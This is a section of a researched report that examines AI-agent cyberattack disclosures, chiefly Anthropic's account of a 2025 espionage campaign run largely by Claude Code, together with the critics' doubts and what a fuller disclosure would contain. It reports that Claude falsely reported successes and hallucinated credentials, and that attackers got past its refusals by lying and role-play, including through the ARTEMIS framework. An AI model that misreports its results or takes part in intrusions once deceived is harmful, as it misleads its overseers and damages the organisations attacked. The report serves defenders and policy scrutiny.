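In another case from May, a suspected Chinese attacker used two agent frameworks, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. The frameworks chose tools and tested for weaknesses with little supervision. But Google found that attackers most often used language models for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary people do.

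Google's next report, in September, includes a campaign that agents ran almost by themselves. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials from there in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* adds that the agents took thousands of credentials and fixed technical problems without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

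Google still calls the shift incremental. It had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to find unknown flaws and exploit them against real targets. GTG-10007 came close, because its agents wrote exploits and tested them on copies of network equipment. A separate process tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at government organisations. Anthropic does not say whether a person had to connect that process to the agents' work.

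OpenAI's 2026 reports provide less evidence about intrusions. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, says that attackers typically combine AI with older tools and sometimes use several models. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked for code to automate logins and manage activity on several social media platforms, but for propaganda rather than hacking.

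Anthropic and Google have both documented campaigns run largely by AI agents. These campaigns have spread to many kinds of attackers, but the evidence does not show that they have become the usual way to attack. The only published share that comes close to measuring how common they are is the 6.5 per cent for lateral movement, which covers one company's users up to March 2026.

Later figures may be harder to get. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year attackers would run models on their own machines, where developers could no longer see their activity. The prediction was too early, since many attackers were still using Claude in 2026. But some hid another way, by stealing the keys that companies' software uses to access AI services. GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing its requests with those of the keys' legitimate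 owners.

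## How far the disclosures can be checked

Outsiders can check very little of either disclosure. No victim or government is known to have publicly confirmed what Claude did in the 2025 campaigns or how often it succeeded. Much of the criticism of Anthropic's November report was about this lack of evidence, but few critics denied that attackers had used Claude Code to break into real networks.

### What rests on Anthropic's word

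For the espionage campaign, Anthropic published descriptions and estimates but none of the records behind them.

| Subject | What Anthropic published | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Their number and four broad sectors | Nothing, unless a target comes forward |
| Successful intrusions | "A handful", with a few anonymous examples | Nothing, unless a victim comes forward |
| Tools | Types of tool and how the attackers connected them | That such tools exist and that Claude can run them |
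| Logs | None | Nothing |
| Indicators of compromise | None | Nothing, except for partners who received them privately |
| Claude's share of the work | An estimate without the calculation | Whether it fits the two timed examples |
| False findings | Kinds of error, without a rate | That similar agents make similar errors |
| Chinese state involvement | Short descriptions of the clues | Very little, because the strongest clues are secret |

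Readers can also compare Anthropic's accounts with each other, and the wording varies. In its announcement, Anthropic says Claude "occasionally" hallucinated credentials. Logan Graham told Congress that the models "frequently" hallucinated, and gave false credentials as an example. In his written testimony, he describes the targets as roughly 30 "entities" in one passage and roughly 30 "systems" in another. If some organisations owned several of those systems, the attackers targeted fewer organisations and succeeded against a larger share of them. These differences seem to come from loose summaries of one investigation rather than from invention, but they are a reason not to rely on Anthropic's exact words.

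The August report on the extortion campaign contains more illustrations but no more evidence, because its ransom notes and session summary are simulations and Anthropic named none of the 17 organisations. The attacker demanded Bitcoin, and Bitcoin transactions are public, so anyone could easily have looked for ransom payments if Anthropic had published the attacker's addresses.

### The missing indicators

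Kevin Beaumont also complained that the November report had no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote, according to CyberScoop. A security specialist known as djnn made the same criticism in a post quoted by The Stack, and listed what such reports usually contain, including domain names, file hashes, internet addresses with dates, the names of the tools and a list of ATT&CK techniques. djnn also asked how an emergency response team is supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network.

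Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that without indicators, an organisation cannot tell whether the same attackers have been in its own network. If Anthropic had published the addresses the spies used, Harbour Dental Supplies could have searched its gateway records for them. Instead, Harbour would have had to rely on Anthropic to notice the attack and warn it. Murray pointed out that CISA and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage operation. Volexity had done so in October for the phishing group UTA0388.

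Jacob Klein of Anthropic replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. CyberScoop did not quote him giving a reason.

Sharing indicators privately protects the partners that receive them but leaves out most small organisations. It also provides some indirect evidence that the campaign was real, since a partner that found the indicators worthless could have said so. But partners may have agreed to keep quiet, and none is known to have described what it received.

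Anthropic has since supplied some of the information that djnn listed as missing. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues published a count of the ATT&CK techniques and a fuller account of one intrusion. They report that Claude took credentials from AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's cloud service for storing passwords and keys. That detail could help only the victim, by letting it recognise itself in the account.

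Outsiders would need the logs of Claude's sessions to settle the main argument, which is about how much Claude did by itself. Even a full set of indicators would not have been enough. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, said he wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

### Doubts that Claude worked so well for the attackers

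Tentler also told Ars Technica, a technology news site, that he refused to believe attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that he asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time. Murray was similarly doubtful, because he thought Anthropic's account implied that Claude Code had been more reliable for the spies than it usually is for other people.

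Part of the answer is that the figure of 80 to 90 per cent describes Claude's share of the work, not how often it did what the attackers wanted. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, and Murray suggests that Claude's false reports of success may partly explain why. The spies' experience with Claude may therefore have been closer to Tentler's than he assumed.

The attackers also didn't need special access to get Claude to help them. Claude Code bluntly refused when Murray asked it to write a hacking program, but he noted that people had been getting around such refusals with role-play since the first days of ChatGPT. The ARTEMIS experiment supports this, because Claude Sonnet 4 attacked a university network when run in the ARTEMIS framework, after refusing the same task in Claude Code. Anthropic could have answered Tentler more fully by publishing how many of the spies' requests Claude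 refused and how many of its attempts failed.

### Accusations of marketing and lobbying

The security professional Daniel Card called Anthropic's report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar reports that other researchers suspected the company of exaggerating what its models could do or of stoking fears about an AI race with China.

Yann LeCun made his accusation about open models in a reply to US Senator Chris Murphy, who had reacted to Anthropic's report with alarm. LeCun told Murphy he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that lobbied for them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* adds that LeCun reposted an analysis in which someone had asked Claude to look for evidence in the report. Claude had no more information about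 the campaign than any other reader, so the analysis could at most confirm that the published evidence was thin.

In its report, Anthropic recommends that companies share threat information, improve detection and strengthen safety controls, but it does not propose restricting open models. At the December hearing, Graham asked for government testing of models, better information sharing and continued limits on advanced chip sales to China. The chip limits would hold back Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open-weight models, so LeCun's suspicion has some basis. But having something to gain does not make Anthropic's account false, and LeCun's employer, Meta, had published open-weight models of its own.

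The Stack gives a better reason for distrust by noting that an Anthropic executive had overstated Claude's hacking ability before. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan examined Clinton's example and found that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. Heelan could correct him only because Clinton had published the example, and outsiders have no comparable material from the espionage campaign to examine.

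On the other hand, Anthropic admits in the report that attackers used Claude to break into governments and large companies, and that they got past its safeguards by lying. These admissions look bad for Anthropic, which is some evidence that the report is honest, but a story about Claude doing the work of a whole team of hackers also advertises Claude, which weakens that evidence. Anthropic itself argues that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

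The admission that Claude invented findings is stronger evidence. It makes the product look unreliable and weakens the headline claim about autonomy, so it is hard to see why a company would include it for marketing. Inventing the campaign would also have been very risky, since Anthropic said it had contacted victims, authorities and other AI developers, any of whom could have contradicted it. The campaign therefore very likely took place. There is much less support for the estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of it, because a company can report a real attack and still overstate its model's part in it.

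### Experts who thought the campaign mattered anyway

Jen Easterly credited Anthropic for going public but said it had left out how the chains of agents operated, where the model hallucinated and how often people had to step in. She wrote that without prompts, code samples and details of failures, defenders would find it harder to learn from the case and anticipate the next one.

Murray was unimpressed by the evidence, but he did not find Anthropic's claims especially surprising, because many tasks in an intrusion resemble the programming that Claude Code already does. He concluded that the report was a timely reminder to invest in security, and that defenders would be foolish to assume AI hacking would stay as limited as it was.

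Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes three academics who disagree about the autonomy but all consider the case important. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" but was worried by how far the AI had coordinated them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account plausible but probably overstated. He said some details seemed realistic, including the false findings and the small number of successful break-ins. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90 per cent figure and described a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. She also thought existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies.

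Mitrokotsa and Anthropic both describe Claude mapping networks, writing exploits and collecting credentials while people approved the important steps. They differ mainly over whether to call that autonomy. But if Ajao is right that Claude did much less than Anthropic says, defenders would have less reason to prepare for one operator attacking dozens of organisations at once.

### The congressional hearing

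On 26 November 2025 Republican committee leaders asked Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the campaign "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". That was more cautious than Anthropic's announcement, which described an attack carried out "without substantial human intervention".

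Graham testified to Congress under oath on 17 December. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, which makes his statements about the victims, the indicators and China's involvement somewhat more credible. But his team tests models, while Klein's team investigates attackers, so he may have been relying on colleagues for much of what he said.

Nobody at the hearing provided independent evidence. The transcript published by the House Committee on Homeland Security lists four witnesses, all from private companies, and no victim or government investigator. Representative Dale Strong asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see when attackers misuse AI tools, and Graham said he did not know. Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the department had worked with Anthropic, and Graham could not name one. The government may still have examined the case, but the hearing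 did not establish that it had.

Google was one of the companies that might have received the indicators, and one of its vice presidents, Royal Hansen, was on the same panel. The members did not ask him whether Google had received them or had seen the same attackers. The session also covered quantum computing and data centres, and the only written follow-up question to Graham was about the safety of AI in an era of quantum computing.

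Some accounts of the campaign have added details that Anthropic never reported. Michael Coates, a security investor on the panel, cited Anthropic's report as the source for attacks on targets "across the United States". Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, published by the training organisation SANS, describes about 30 American targets. Graham's testimony supports neither version. Coates and Lee both treated the campaign as a turning point, but they rely on Anthropic's account and so do not independently confirm it.

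### Evidence since the disclosures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on Anthropic's account of the campaign. It presents the figure of 80 to 90 per cent as what "one AI developer reported" and does not endorse it. It treats attackers' use of AI for phishing and deepfakes as confirmed in real operations, but finds only "indications" that AI can meaningfully help with stealing data and developing attacks. It also warns that threat reports rarely show whether AI caused a change in the number of attacks, since better detection could produce the same trend.

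Guru and colleagues' study adds detail but also comes from Anthropic, and Klein is one of its three authors. The American telecommunications company Verizon included some of the study's results in its 2026 report on data breaches. This gave the results a wider audience but did not test them, because Anthropic had supplied the data. MITRE's page on the campaign has the same limitation.

Two other cases are better corroborated. Volexity and OpenAI both investigated UTA0388, and Microsoft and Anthropic both reported on the group that attacked hotel WiFi. In each case, an outside company had seen the attack directly. No comparable second account of either 2025 Claude campaign is known.

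The evidence is much better for the general claim that attackers use AI agents in live intrusions. The attackers' files that Hunt.io and Dream found in 2026 provide evidence that does not rely on Anthropic's statements. They make Anthropic's 2025 account more plausible, but they cannot confirm how independently Claude worked in that campaign, whether it was the first of its kind or whether the Chinese state was behind it.

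### What a fuller disclosure would contain

Anthropic could answer many of the critics without naming the victims. A fuller report on the espionage campaign would include:

- a list of the roughly 30 targets by sector and region, with the stage each attack reached and the reason it stopped
- the version of Claude, the names of the hacking tools and the indicators of compromise
- the definition and calculation behind the figure of 80 to 90 per cent
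- the number of credentials Claude reported and the number that worked
- the number of times operators approved, rejected or corrected Claude's plans
- edited logs of at least one successful intrusion and one failed one

Some of these checks would take little work. Anthropic estimated four to six decision points for each attack, so 30 targets would have produced at most about 180 decisions. A few analysts could classify all of them in days, which would show how closely the operators supervised Claude.

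Publishing logs is harder because they contain stolen data, and the spies' prompts could teach other attackers how to deceive Claude. But Anthropic's September 2026 report does include snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

Anthropic would still choose which parts of the logs to show, and it could pick the most impressive ones. An outside investigator could avoid this by reading the complete logs in confidence, comparing them with the records of a victim who agreed to take part, and publishing the conclusions without needing Anthropic's approval. The victim's records would show which of Claude's reported successes were real, and Claude's logs would show who decided on each step.
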